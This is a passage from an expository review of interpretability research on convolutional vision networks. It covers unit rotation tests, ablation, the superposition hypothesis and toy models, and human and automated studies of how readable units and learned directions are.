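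Network Dissection uses activations from further down the range, taking the top 0.5% of positions in the whole dataset. Bau and colleagues applied it to the 256 units of AlexNet's conv5 layer and then to a rotated copy of the layer. They multiplied each activation vector by a random rotation matrix, which preserves distances and angles but makes each axis of the copy a random mixture of all 256 units. The copy had 80% fewer unique detectors, whereas the number should have stayed about the same if random directions were as meaningful as units. When they rotated the layer in small steps, the number declined as the rotation grew.

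Because *Q* has an exact inverse, the rest of the network can undo the rotation and return the same answer for every image. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn from rotated values without being given the inverse. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet, rotated their output, and retrained the last three layers from scratch. Accuracy on 365 scene categories reached 51.7%, against 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without the rotation. Layers with readable and unreadable units can therefore be equally useful, so a network's accuracy doesn't indicate whether its units mean anything.

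The two groups' results contradict each other less than their conclusions do. Among the rotated directions, Zhou and colleagues found a head detector whose top patches looked highly consistent. Judged by eye, this random direction was as good as the best head unit, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower, as the dog-and-car example would suggest.

Zhou and colleagues also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet objects. The number of detectors dropped in both, and it dropped further in the scene network, which started with more. This is good evidence that the units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer are better than random directions at matching concepts people have words for. But random directions are a weak baseline, and the experiment leaves open whether a carefully chosen set of directions would do better than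 the units.

### Why training might favour the axes

The ReLU treats each unit separately and leaves no negative values behind, which can pull features towards the axes. Take two features and the patterns they leave in a layer of three units. Before the ReLU, the patterns can be at right angles because positive and negative products of matching entries cancel, as they did for (1, 1) and (1, −1). Afterwards no product is negative, so the sum is zero only if every product is zero, which means that no unit is active in both patterns. For example:

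- (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0) give 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, and share no unit.
- (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0) give 2 + 3 + 0 = 5, and share two.

If a layer's features remain at right angles after the ReLU, each feature has its own group of units. When there are as many features as units, each group can contain only one unit, so the code is local.

The ReLU gives a network a reason to line features up with units, but the network does not have to keep its features at right angles, because the next layer can use negative weights to separate patterns that overlap. For example, given the patterns (1, 1) and (1, 0), the weights (0, 1) respond only to the first and the weights (1, −1) only to the second.

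One test is whether different networks arrive at the same axes. Most earlier comparisons could not have detected this, because the common measures of similarity between two networks ignore rotations by design (Khosla and Williams, 2023, *Soft Matching Distance*). They cannot distinguish AlexNet's conv5 layer from the rotated copy. An axis-sensitive comparison uses some of the images to pair each unit in one network with the most similar unit in another, then measures how well the pairs agree on the remaining images. The matching is then repeated after rotating the first network. If the axes are arbitrary, the agreement does not change.

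In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report that the axes are consistent across CNNs with different architectures and training goals, and even between CNNs and the brain areas that process the same kind of input. They call these axes privileged and report that they need fewer active units and less wiring to the next stage. De Varda and colleagues applied the same matching procedure to language models and found a much weaker effect. Agreement between models averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, well below what the best rotation could achieve. De Varda and colleagues say the original axes come much closer to the best possible ones in CNNs. This partly addresses a limitation of Bau and colleagues' experiment, which compared the original axes only with random directions.

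Agreement between networks does not show that a unit has a single meaning. Two networks might both develop a unit for "dog or car", and this would count as a successful match. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that a privileged axis need not stand for a single feature. But a shared set of axes does rule out the idea that a CNN's units are an accident of how training rotated the representation space.

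Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether a network's axes help it perform its task. They trained 180 small CNNs to classify images, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. In every layer they tested, the networks that matched were more accurate, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. They see this as support for the idea that ReLU and similar functions make some axes better than others. But their measure of alignment depends on the information in the whole layer as well as on single units, so the networks that avoided the reference axes may have done worse because they lost useful information, not because of the axes themselves.

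Some evidence also suggests that the tendency of concepts to align with single units, the axes of the representation, is fragile. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with batch normalisation, a common technique that standardises each unit's values during training. Accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell sharply. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns. This remains a guess, since standardising each unit separately does not itself rotate the axes.

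### What happens without a unit

A unit may respond to trees even if the network doesn't use that response. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) examines how much a single unit contributes to accuracy and which of its characteristics predict that contribution. The obvious test is to set a unit's output to zero and see what goes wrong.

Bau and colleagues did this in 2020 with the VGG-16 scene classifier that contained the aeroplane unit. They had labelled its units with an updated version of Network Dissection, which uses the top 1% of each unit's values and gets its labels from a second network that outlines objects. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. For each scene category, they removed units one at a time, ranked them by how much each removal hurt classification of that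 category, and tested the ranking on new images.

For "ski resort", the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. With all 512 units, the network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes with a balanced accuracy of 81.4%. Accuracy fell to 64.0% without these four units, and to 53.5%, little better than guessing, without the top twenty. With only those twenty, it was still 77.7%. Across categories, removing a category's top twenty units lowered accuracy for it to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

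So the network does use the units that Network Dissection labels, at least in this layer. Removing the twenty units that matter most for ski resorts lowered accuracy over all 365 categories only from 53.3% to 52.6%, so measuring importance by overall accuracy would have made them seem nearly useless.

Other categories also rely on these units. Choosing the top twenty units for each of 365 categories makes 7,300 selections from only 512 units, so the average unit is among the top twenty for about 14 categories. This could mean that units are entangled, or that they represent things like snow and trees that occur in many scenes. Bau and colleagues' results favour the second reading, because units that were important to many categories matched a concept better than those that were important to one or none. "Ski resort" is thus distributed over units that people can interpret individually, as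 "car" is in a network with a wheel unit.

The experiment lacks the rotation test's main strength, a comparison between units and other directions. Bau and colleagues removed only units, so we can't tell whether deleting a well-chosen direction for snow would have impaired recognition of ski resorts more, or recognition of other scenes less, than deleting the snow unit did.

They also removed units from a generator that draws churches. Removing 20 tree units erased more than half the area of the trees, and the network filled in the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden. Tables and chairs in conference rooms were harder to remove. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), an earlier study of such generators, removing 20 of 512 units made them smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated them. Its explanation is that chairs are so essential to conference rooms that the network never learned to leave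 them out. It is equally possible that chairs depend on many more than 20 units.

### Features that need several units

A unit can be the best single axis for a concept and still poorly describe how the network represents it. Rombach and colleagues accept that units are more interpretable than random directions, but cite later work that found concepts distributed in Hinton's many-to-many sense. The low IoU scores also suggest this. Even the aeroplane unit, a featured example, had an IoU of only 0.09 with the outlines of aeroplanes. The threshold and the coarse map explain some of the low score, but other units may still contribute substantially.

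Network Dissection also covers only the convolutional layers, because it needs a map of where a unit is active. The later, fully connected layers in networks like AlexNet have no such map. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that hidden units in these layers tend to respond to a variety of concepts. The image optimised to activate one unit was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, a pairing that is a much better candidate for real entanglement than horses and dogs.

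Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested whether a layer separates content (what a picture shows) from style (how it looks) in a way that single units might not reveal. Using pictures of many scenes in many artistic styles, they tried to split the layer in three ways: by sorting its units into a content group and a style group, by rotating the axes first, and by applying a more flexible linear transformation that can also stretch and slant the axes. To judge each split, they looked up each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each part. In Swin, a vision transformer, sorting the units barely separated the two, as pictures of the same style were only 1.1 times as common among the neighbours in the style part as in the content part. Rotation raised this ratio to 7.2, and the flexible transformation raised it to 16.1. The flexible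 transformation also gave the best separation in two families of CNNs, VGG and ConvNeXt, but in ResNets all three methods gave poor results for style.

A unit can carry both content and style without being polysemantic. A unit for striped fur would be easy to interpret, even though it would carry information about both the animal and the surface of the picture. But someone who read that layer one unit at a time couldn't discover that content and style are separable in it, because they separate only along directions that combine many units.

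## The case that features are stored as overlapping directions

What holds for content and style may hold for much of what a network represents. On one influential view, a CNN keeps its features intact but packs them closely together, and people find mixtures because they look at single units instead of the directions that correspond to features. Offert and Bell, by contrast, wrote that a CNN dissolves concepts as it learns them. Both views imply that nobody can read such a network one unit at a time, but they differ over whether someone who knew the right directions could read it.

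The view combines two hypotheses. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a direction, and a layer's activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The two-unit layer for dogs and cars is an example. Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer also has more features than dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles and some must overlap. Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out whether training produces such a code, and under what conditions.

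### A layer with too few dimensions

The toy model compresses a list of *n* numbers into a narrow layer and is trained to reconstruct the list from it. Each number represents the strength of one feature, such as a floppy ear. Elhage and colleagues generated the numbers at random. Each feature has a strength between 0 and 1 if it is present, which happens with probability *p*, and a value of 0 otherwise. Because the researchers invented the features, they could check exactly how the network stored them, which nobody can do for a CNN trained on photographs.

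A matrix *W* turns the list *x* into an activation vector *Wx* with only *m* entries, where *m* is smaller than *n*. Column *i* of the matrix, *Wᵢ*, is the direction of feature *i*. The network then computes its reconstruction:

*x*′ = ReLU(*WᵀWx* + *b*).

Multiplying by *Wᵀ* measures how far the activation vector points along each feature's direction. This gives one reading per feature, to which the network adds a constant, the bias *b*. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the loss

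*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *Iᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*)²,

where *Iᵢ* is the importance of feature *i*. In an ImageNet classifier, which has to tell many breeds of dog apart, floppy ears would get a high value.

If only feature *j* is present, at strength 1, the reading for any other feature *i* before the bias is added is *Wᵢ* · *Wⱼ*, the overlap between the two directions. This reading should be zero, because feature *i* is absent. Elhage and colleagues call this false signal "interference".

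Without the ReLU, overlap never pays. Elhage and colleagues adapt a formula by Saxe and colleagues to show that such a linear network in effect minimises

Σᵢ *Iᵢ*(1 − ‖*Wᵢ*‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *Iⱼ*(*Wᵢ* · *Wⱼ*)².

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. The linear networks learned the best compromise, which is to give each of the *m* most important features its own dimension and ignore the rest.

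The ReLU reduces interference between overlapping features because it sets negative readings to zero. For example, two features can share a single dimension with weights 1 and −1. If only the first is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 1 and 0. If only the second is present, the readings become 0 and 1. Both results are correct. The code fails only when the features occur together, because they cancel and both readings are 0.

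Shi and colleagues calculate the resulting error when a feature that is present always has strength 1. A network that reserves the dimension for the first feature misses the second every time it occurs, so its expected squared error is *p*. A network that shares the dimension makes two errors whenever both features occur, which happens with probability *p*², so its expected squared error is 2*p*². Sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.01, its error is 0.0002 instead of 0.01. A purely linear readout of the shared dimension cannot get close to this error, however rare the features are, because it leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

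### Five features in two dimensions

When Elhage and colleagues trained the model with five features and two dimensions, the number of features it stored depended on how rare they were. When all features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions 72 degrees apart, forming a pentagon.

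In a regular pentagon of directions of length 1, neighbouring directions overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, and directions two steps apart overlap by cos 144° = −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative overlaps, and a bias of −0.31 on every reading removes the positive ones. The table shows the readings before and after the bias and the ReLU, for an image with only feature 1 and for one with features 1 and 3, all at strength 1.

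| Feature | Feature 1 alone: before | After | Features 1 and 3: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When one feature is present, the network's output is nonzero only for that feature, but the value is 0.69 instead of 1. The trained models partly correct this with longer weight vectors. If every weight vector has length 1.20 and the bias is −0.45, the output for the present feature is 1 and the outputs for the absent features are still 0. Weak features are still underestimated, and a feature at strength 0.5 produces an output of only 0.28.

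When features 1 and 3 are both present, the network's output shows neither of them and instead shows feature 2, which is absent. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along feature 2. The layer therefore contains the same two numbers as it would for feature 2 alone at strength 0.62, and no method of reading the layer could distinguish the two cases. Unlike the dog-and-car layer before its ReLU, this code loses information for some combinations of features.

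Other combinations cause no error. If neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both present, each raises the other's reading by 0.31, the bias subtracts 0.31, and both read exactly 1. It therefore matters which features are neighbours. Elhage and colleagues trained models on features that always occur together and on features that never do. The models placed features that occur together at right angles where there was room, and side by side where there wasn't. Features that never occur together pointed in opposite directions.

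The hypothesis can therefore be tested in a CNN, where polysemantic units should tend to mix things that rarely appear in the same photograph. It would also explain how different CNNs could develop the same mixed units, since photographs with similar statistics would lead them to combine the same features.

### Why rarity makes the errors affordable

If the five features are independent and each is present 5% of the time, exactly one is present in 20% of cases, and two or more are present in only 2%. The pentagon with longer directions makes errors only when two or more features are present. If features always have strength 1 when present, its expected squared error is about 0.03. Reserving the two dimensions for two features gives an error of 0.15, because the network misses the other three. If each feature were present half the time, two or more would be present in 81% of cases, and the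 pentagon would usually be wrong.

Many visual features are rare in this sense. Elhage and colleagues point out that most positions in an image do not contain a curve, a horizontal edge or a dog's head. If a network can recognise thousands of such features, only a few will be present at any one position, so representing an extra feature can improve the network's performance more than occasional confusion between features harms it.

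The two-dimensional example also exaggerates the confusion between features, because directions can overlap much less in a wide layer. The squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/*m* in a layer with *m* units, so a typical overlap is about 0.04 when *m* is 512. The number of directions that can fit with overlaps below a fixed limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But small overlaps add up when many features are present. With 50 random features at full strength, the false signal on an absent one would typically be about √(50/512) ≈ 0.31, as large as between neighbours in the pentagon. Superposition is therefore limited more by how many features are present at once than by how many the network stores.

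If features are stored as overlapping directions, that would explain why a CNN's representations are "distributed" and "entangled", as Offert and Bell describe them, even if the network has formed concepts. A feature whose direction combines many units is distributed over them. When there are more such features than units, some units must help represent several features, so the features' representations are entangled.

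### From overlapping directions to mixed units

The model so far is an imperfect stand-in for a CNN layer because it applies the ReLU to the reconstruction but not to the narrow layer. As a result, nothing makes the directions align with individual units, and rotating the pentagon would not change the output. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second version with a ReLU on the narrow layer too, using ten features and five units. Because these models were hard to train, they trained 1,000 for each level of rarity and examined the one with the lowest loss.

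When each feature was present at least half the time, every unit responded to a single feature. When each was present 4% of the time or less, every feature corresponded to a pair of units. Five units form ten pairs, and each unit belongs to four of them, so each unit helped represent four features.

Suppose such a code gives feature A units 1 and 2, feature B units 1 and 3, and feature C units 2 and 4. The next layer can read A by adding units 1 and 2 and subtracting 1. If A is present, the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only B is present, unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off, so the result is 0. Unit 1 responds to A, B and two more features, but the next layer can still distinguish them all by combining units. The code again confuses some combinations of features. If B and C occur together, units 1 and 2 are both on, so A reads 1 although it is absent.

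When features were present between 20% and 50% of the time, the best model contained both clean and mixed units. It gave the three most important features a unit each and stored three others in the remaining two units. Clean units, such as the aeroplane unit and the other object detectors that Bau and colleagues found, are therefore compatible with superposition.

The ReLU on the narrow layer isn't useful in this second version, though, and the networks avoided its effects where possible. A third version made it useful by requiring the network to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features, which can be positive or negative, with only 40 units. The obvious method uses two units per feature, one for each sign, so it would cover only 20 features. When features were rarer, the trained networks covered more than 20 by sharing units, which shows that a network can calculate with features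 in superposition as well as store them.

Many of the mixed units in this third version had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for one or more others. The crowd workers who described AlexNet's units could easily have called such a unit clean, because they saw only the patches that activated it most.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real networks, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. They suspect that the neat shapes are partly specific to the toy model, and Shi and colleagues note that a related model with a different loss forms one large block of overlapping features instead of small polygons. The general result, that rare features share dimensions, depends less on such details than the pentagon arrangement does.

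### Other ways to get a mixed unit

A toy model can show that superposition makes units polysemantic, but not that superposition is why a given unit in a trained CNN is polysemantic. There are at least three other possible causes.

One possible explanation is a harmless rotation, as in the dog-and-car layer. This cannot be the whole explanation in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, where the units matched concepts much better than randomly rotated axes did. A partial rotation, affecting some features but not others, is still possible. That would help interpretability, because researchers could undo the rotation without losing information.

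Chance can also put two features on the same unit. Before training, a network's weights are random, so each feature activates some units slightly more than others. If training then strengthens the unit each feature activates most, two features can end up on the same unit even when other units are free. If ten features each settle on one of 100 units at random, the probability that at least two of them choose the same unit is 37%. According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that random initialisation can lead several features toward the same unit, and that noise or a penalty for using many units at once can keep them there. They established the mechanism in simplified models with enough dimensions for every feature, and also observed it in trained ones.

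The third explanation is that a single class can have many appearances. The label "sunglass" covers pictures of people wearing sunglasses and close-ups of lenses that reflect a landscape. A network might detect these with different units and add them up to score the class, which would spread "sunglass" over several units even if the network had enough dimensions. A single hidden unit might also respond to both, and would look polysemantic to anyone who did not know what the pictures had in common. This is a good explanation of why classes are distributed, and of the composite pictures that Offert and Bell compare to Cubist paintings, but a poor one of a unit that responds to yellow dogs and bathtubs, which have no class in common.

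Scarcity of dimensions is what sets superposition apart from all three, and Scherlis and colleagues (2022) worked out how a network should ration them. As Shi and colleagues present it, each feature *i* has a capacity,

*Cᵢ* = ‖*Wᵢ*‖⁴ / Σⱼ(*Wᵢ* · *Wⱼ*)²,

where *j* runs over all features, including *i*. The capacity is 1 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all others, and lower if they overlap. In the pentagon, it is 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 0.4 for each feature, and the five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. The total can never exceed that number, so a network can give one feature more capacity only by giving others less.

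In Scherlis and colleagues' model, the best allocation gives each important feature a full dimension and unimportant features none. Features in between share dimensions, but only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a feature's value divided by the square of its average squared value, and it is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. A feature that is present with probability *p*, and is equally likely to be 1 or −1 when present and 0 otherwise, has a kurtosis of 1/*p*, so it can share dimensions if it is present less than a third of the time. This threshold is specific to one loss, but it makes the role of rarity precise. The model also implies that the most important features should have directions of their own, even in a layer with more features than dimensions.

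Widening a layer might help show why its units mix features. If the cause is a shortage of dimensions, more units should relieve the mixing. If the cause is chance, more units should make collisions less frequent without ending them, and if it is a rotation, there is no particular reason for them to help. Kong and colleagues (2026), as described by Shi and colleagues, did something similar by splitting each unit into several with fewer connections, keeping the number of non-zero weights the same. On small logical tasks, this reduced measures of polysemanticity and raised accuracy, most of all where units had many features to represent. It also improved convolutional networks. These results fit the idea that crowded units limit a network's performance, but they do not establish superposition as the cause, because more units would also make chance collisions rarer.

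### Evidence from trained networks

Demonstrating superposition in a trained CNN requires finding more features than the layer has dimensions and showing that all of them can be read from the layer with reasonable accuracy. A list of polysemantic units is not evidence enough to establish either point. Shi and colleagues conclude that the relative contributions of rotation, chance and superposition to mixed units in a trained model "have not been measured".

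The evidence from CNNs is indirect. Elhage and colleagues report that in GoogLeNet the share of polysemantic units increases with depth. They suggest this is because later layers represent rarer features, such as floppy ears rather than edges, and rare features are the ones that should share dimensions. The crowd workers found the later layers of AlexNet easier to describe, which seems to conflict with this. But the networks are different, and a unit can become both easier to name and more polysemantic if its strongest responses all come from one recognisable thing. The GoogLeNet trend fits the hypothesis, but it would also appear if later layers had more features to represent, because more of them would then share units by chance.

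Counting features is a particular problem in vision. ResNet50 has 2,048 units in the layer before its classifier but only 1,000 classes, so each class could have a direction at right angles to all the others, with more than a thousand dimensions left over. Superposition in that layer requires the network to represent many finer properties as well, such as ear shapes, materials and backgrounds. It plausibly does, but nobody has a complete list of them. Counting the directions that a decomposition method extracts does not solve the problem, because the person who runs the method usually decides how many to look for.

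In language models, the number of features is sometimes known. The last step gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, and there are usually many more tokens than dimensions. If each token counts as a feature, some of their directions have to overlap. Liu and colleagues (2025) used this to test how a model's loss depends on its number of dimensions, *m*. Since squared overlaps average 1/*m* when directions are well spread, they argued that loss should fall in proportion to 1/*m*, which means an exponent of 1. They found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in openly available language models. Shi and colleagues, who discuss the result, caution that it covers only the last step and not the layers in between. ImageNet classifiers such as ResNet50 have no comparable excess of labels over dimensions.

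The best-known evidence for clean directions also comes from a language model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions. They found directions in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to such things as the Golden Gate Bridge or brain science. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million directions, about 65% of which were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The linear representation hypothesis predicts readable directions like these. They are weaker evidence for superposition, because Templeton and colleagues assumed it when they chose the method and set the number of directions themselves. Researchers separately dispute whether such methods recover a network's own features.

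Superposition thus remains a hypothesis about trained networks, however well people understand it in toy models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list it alongside linear representation among the field's "core hypotheses" in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. Linear representation is also uncertain for some features. Shi and colleagues cite studies of language models in which some quantities vary along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions. Vision may have similar cases. For example, a CNN covers the possible orientations of a curve with a family of curve detectors. No single direction represents orientation, because a direction can only register more or less of something, and orientation is circular.

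## Whether people can tell what a unit or direction responds to

Even if a network stored every feature along its own direction, people could not read it unless they could recognise the features. The crowd workers who judged descriptions of AlexNet's units only had to say whether a phrase fitted the image patches they were shown. Since 2020, researchers have used a stricter test, in which people study images that activate a unit and then predict its response to a new image. The first scores were very high, but later experiments showed that part of that success had little to do with understanding the unit.

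### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, devised a forced-choice task for the units of GoogLeNet. For each unit, they ranked the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set by the unit's average value across the image. They showed each participant two new photographs, one from near the top of the ranking and one from the bottom. Nine images that activate the unit strongly appeared on one side of them, and nine that activate it least appeared on the other. The participant had to pick the new photograph that activates the unit strongly, so guessing would score 50%.

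In the first experiment, ten people familiar with CNNs answered questions about 45 units. They were right 92% of the time when the surrounding images were photographs, and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images an optimiser had produced for the unit. Without surrounding images, people scored close to chance. Borowski and colleagues drew 36 of the units at random and picked the other nine for being readable. People did only slightly better on those nine, so the high scores did not come from choosing striking units.

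A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 units, found no significant difference between experts and lay people. Participants scored 73% when they saw only one strongly activating photograph, and 91% when they saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs. This supports Offert's 2017 advice to show many images of an internal state instead of one.

Some units were harder than others. The images for the harder units varied more, or shared something that matched no familiar concept. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised when participants got these units right, and could not explain why they did. Three participants said that the weakly activating images had played an important role in their decisions, which suggests a possible explanation.

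Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy to find out how well people could do at best. The strongly activating photograph usually ranked about 100th out of 50,000, and the other was among the last 20. Most photographs that a network processes are much less extreme, so a score of 92% is weak evidence of how well people would predict a unit's response to typical photographs.

### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

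GoogLeNet was also a favourable choice, as its units are reputed to be unusually readable. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used 767 units from nine networks and gave the same task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their attention checks. About 30 people judged each unit.

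The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the nine were vision transformers, and two were trained on 400 million captioned images instead of about a million labelled ones. Zimmermann and colleagues had some reason to expect the bigger networks to be easier to interpret, because a network with more units has less need to store features in superposition, so each unit might respond to fewer unrelated features.

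With photographs, however, people scored about 80% on all nine networks. They did no better on any of the newer networks than on GoogLeNet, and slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret from photographs. A shortage of units could still cause mixing, because a larger network may use its extra units to represent more features and so remain short of them.

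Layer depth mostly made no difference either. Only the two networks trained on captions showed a strong trend, with later layers easier to read than earlier ones. Crowd workers had also found AlexNet's later layers easier to describe, but evidently this pattern does not hold for CNNs in general.

Zimmermann and colleagues made a small change to the task for two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on captions. They kept the same surrounding images but made the two new photographs less extreme. The strongly activating photograph came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the weakly activating one was made less extreme in the same way. Scores fell steeply even at the 99th percentile, and they fell almost to chance when the surrounding images were synthetic. Units that people could interpret well in the easier version did not always remain interpretable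 in the harder one.

This ranking covered ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, so about 12,800 of them activate the unit more strongly than a photograph at the 99th percentile does. That is about as many photographs as ten classes contain. Suppose a unit responds strongly to one breed of dog, which makes up one class of about 1,300 photographs, and weakly to various other things. The new photograph will then almost certainly show one of the other things, and a participant who knows that the unit detects this breed can only guess.

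Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the harder version is fair. In the units they inspected, activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top, so they expect a unit to behave similarly throughout this range. But a class that makes up 0.1% of the photographs would be unlikely to produce a visible peak. The drop is good evidence that people cannot predict a unit's moderate responses, but weaker evidence that they misread its strong ones. The moderate responses still matter, because the next layer adds them to the strong ones.

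### A program in place of the participants

Testing people on whole networks is too expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet alone would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed "in-silico psychophysics", in which a computer model does the task instead of a person. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel developed a version that works for many networks, the Machine Interpretability Score, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024).

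Their program relies on DreamSim, a model tuned to match people's judgements of how alike two images are. Let *E*₊ be the strongly activating images around the edge of the screen and *E*₋ the weakly activating ones. For each new photograph *q*, the program computes

Δ(*q*) = *s*(*q*, *E*₊) − *s*(*q*, *E*₋),

where *s* is the average similarity between the photograph and the images in a set. If *q*₊ is the right answer and *q*₋ the wrong one, the probability of a correct choice is

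*p* = σ(α[Δ(*q*₊) − Δ(*q*₋)]).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and it turns zero into one half. The constant α sets how confident the program's predictions are, and Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel fitted it using 5% of the units that people had already judged. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 trials.

Suppose the right photograph has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating images and 0.3 to the weakly activating ones, while the wrong one has 0.35 and 0.4. The difference is 0.3 for the right photograph and −0.05 for the wrong one. The first is larger, so *p* is above one half and the program favours the right photograph.

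The program's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores for individual units, where chance variation in the human scores would have limited even a perfect measure to about 0.82. For network averages, the correlation was 0.98. To test the program's predictions on new units, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used it to choose the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, then showed them to 236 people. People did best on the units rated easy, worst on those rated hard, and in between on randomly chosen units.

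They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, far too many to test with people. Networks with higher classification accuracy tended to have less readable units, and the same trade-off appeared during training. People's scores had not shown this trade-off, at least with photographs, but they covered only nine networks.

The program predicts which units people find easy using only the images. It compares whole images, two at a time, without identifying what they have in common. People may therefore also be matching images by general appearance, so a high score does not necessarily mean that they have worked out what the unit detects.

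### Units against learned directions

All the human experiments so far had tested single units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel state that they assumed features line up with units. If features instead lie along directions that combine many units, people would be looking at mixtures of features, and a score of 80% would underestimate how interpretable the network is.

In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used ResNet-50 to test this. They chose 80 units from 43 layers. For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used CRAFT, a dictionary-learning method, to describe the layer's activations for these photographs with ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten and ranked photographs by how strongly they activated it, as they did for the unit. One group of people then did the forced-choice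 task for units, and another did it for directions.

The first experiment repeated the earlier design, and its score for units was close to the 83% that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found for ResNet-50. The second experiment addressed a shortcut. If the weakly activating images all show monkeys and so does one of the new photographs, people can infer that the other photograph is the right answer without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin and colleagues therefore looked for weakly activating images from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones, and used broader categories where they could not find enough. The third experiment added synthetic images to the photographs.

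| Experiment | Single units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, as in earlier studies | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Photographs, with image categories controlled | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Photographs and synthetic images together | 74.1% | 80.0% |

Directions scored higher than units in all three experiments, which together yielded 15,720 responses for analysis. Their lead grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points with the control for categories, but this increase was not statistically significant. Colin and colleagues consider the control only partly successful, because some trials allowed only a loose match between categories.

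The lead also grew with depth in each experiment. The superposition hypothesis would explain this if later layers store more features, and rarer ones, as Elhage and colleagues suggested for GoogLeNet. However, the experiments do not distinguish superposition from a rotation of the axes or from features that ended up on the same unit by chance, since in all three cases a well-chosen direction would be cleaner than a unit.

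The comparison somewhat favours directions, because the units were a random sample but each direction was the most prominent of ten, and the other nine may have been harder to interpret. The result suggests that a random unit often has a component that is easier to interpret than the unit itself, but it doesn't show that people can interpret every direction a method extracts.

Colin and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these directions. They set a unit or a direction to zero in the 300 photographs that activated it most and measured the fall in the logit, the raw score for a class before the softmax. Removing a direction lowered the logit more than removing a unit did in all but the first of the network's four blocks of layers, and the difference grew with depth. This partly provides the comparison missing from Bau and colleagues' experiments, which removed only units.

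But a direction spread over many units carries more of a layer's activity than one unit does, so removing it could do more damage even if it represented nothing in particular. A fairer comparison would include random directions spread over equally many units. If removing those did much less damage, that would be stronger evidence that the network relies on the learned directions because of what they represent.

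Colin and colleagues are cautious about the human scores too. They say the task measures visual coherence, or how clearly a set of images belongs together, and call it only a "loose proxy" for interpretability. People can group pictures correctly without being able to explain the grouping.

### What people score when the images explain nothing

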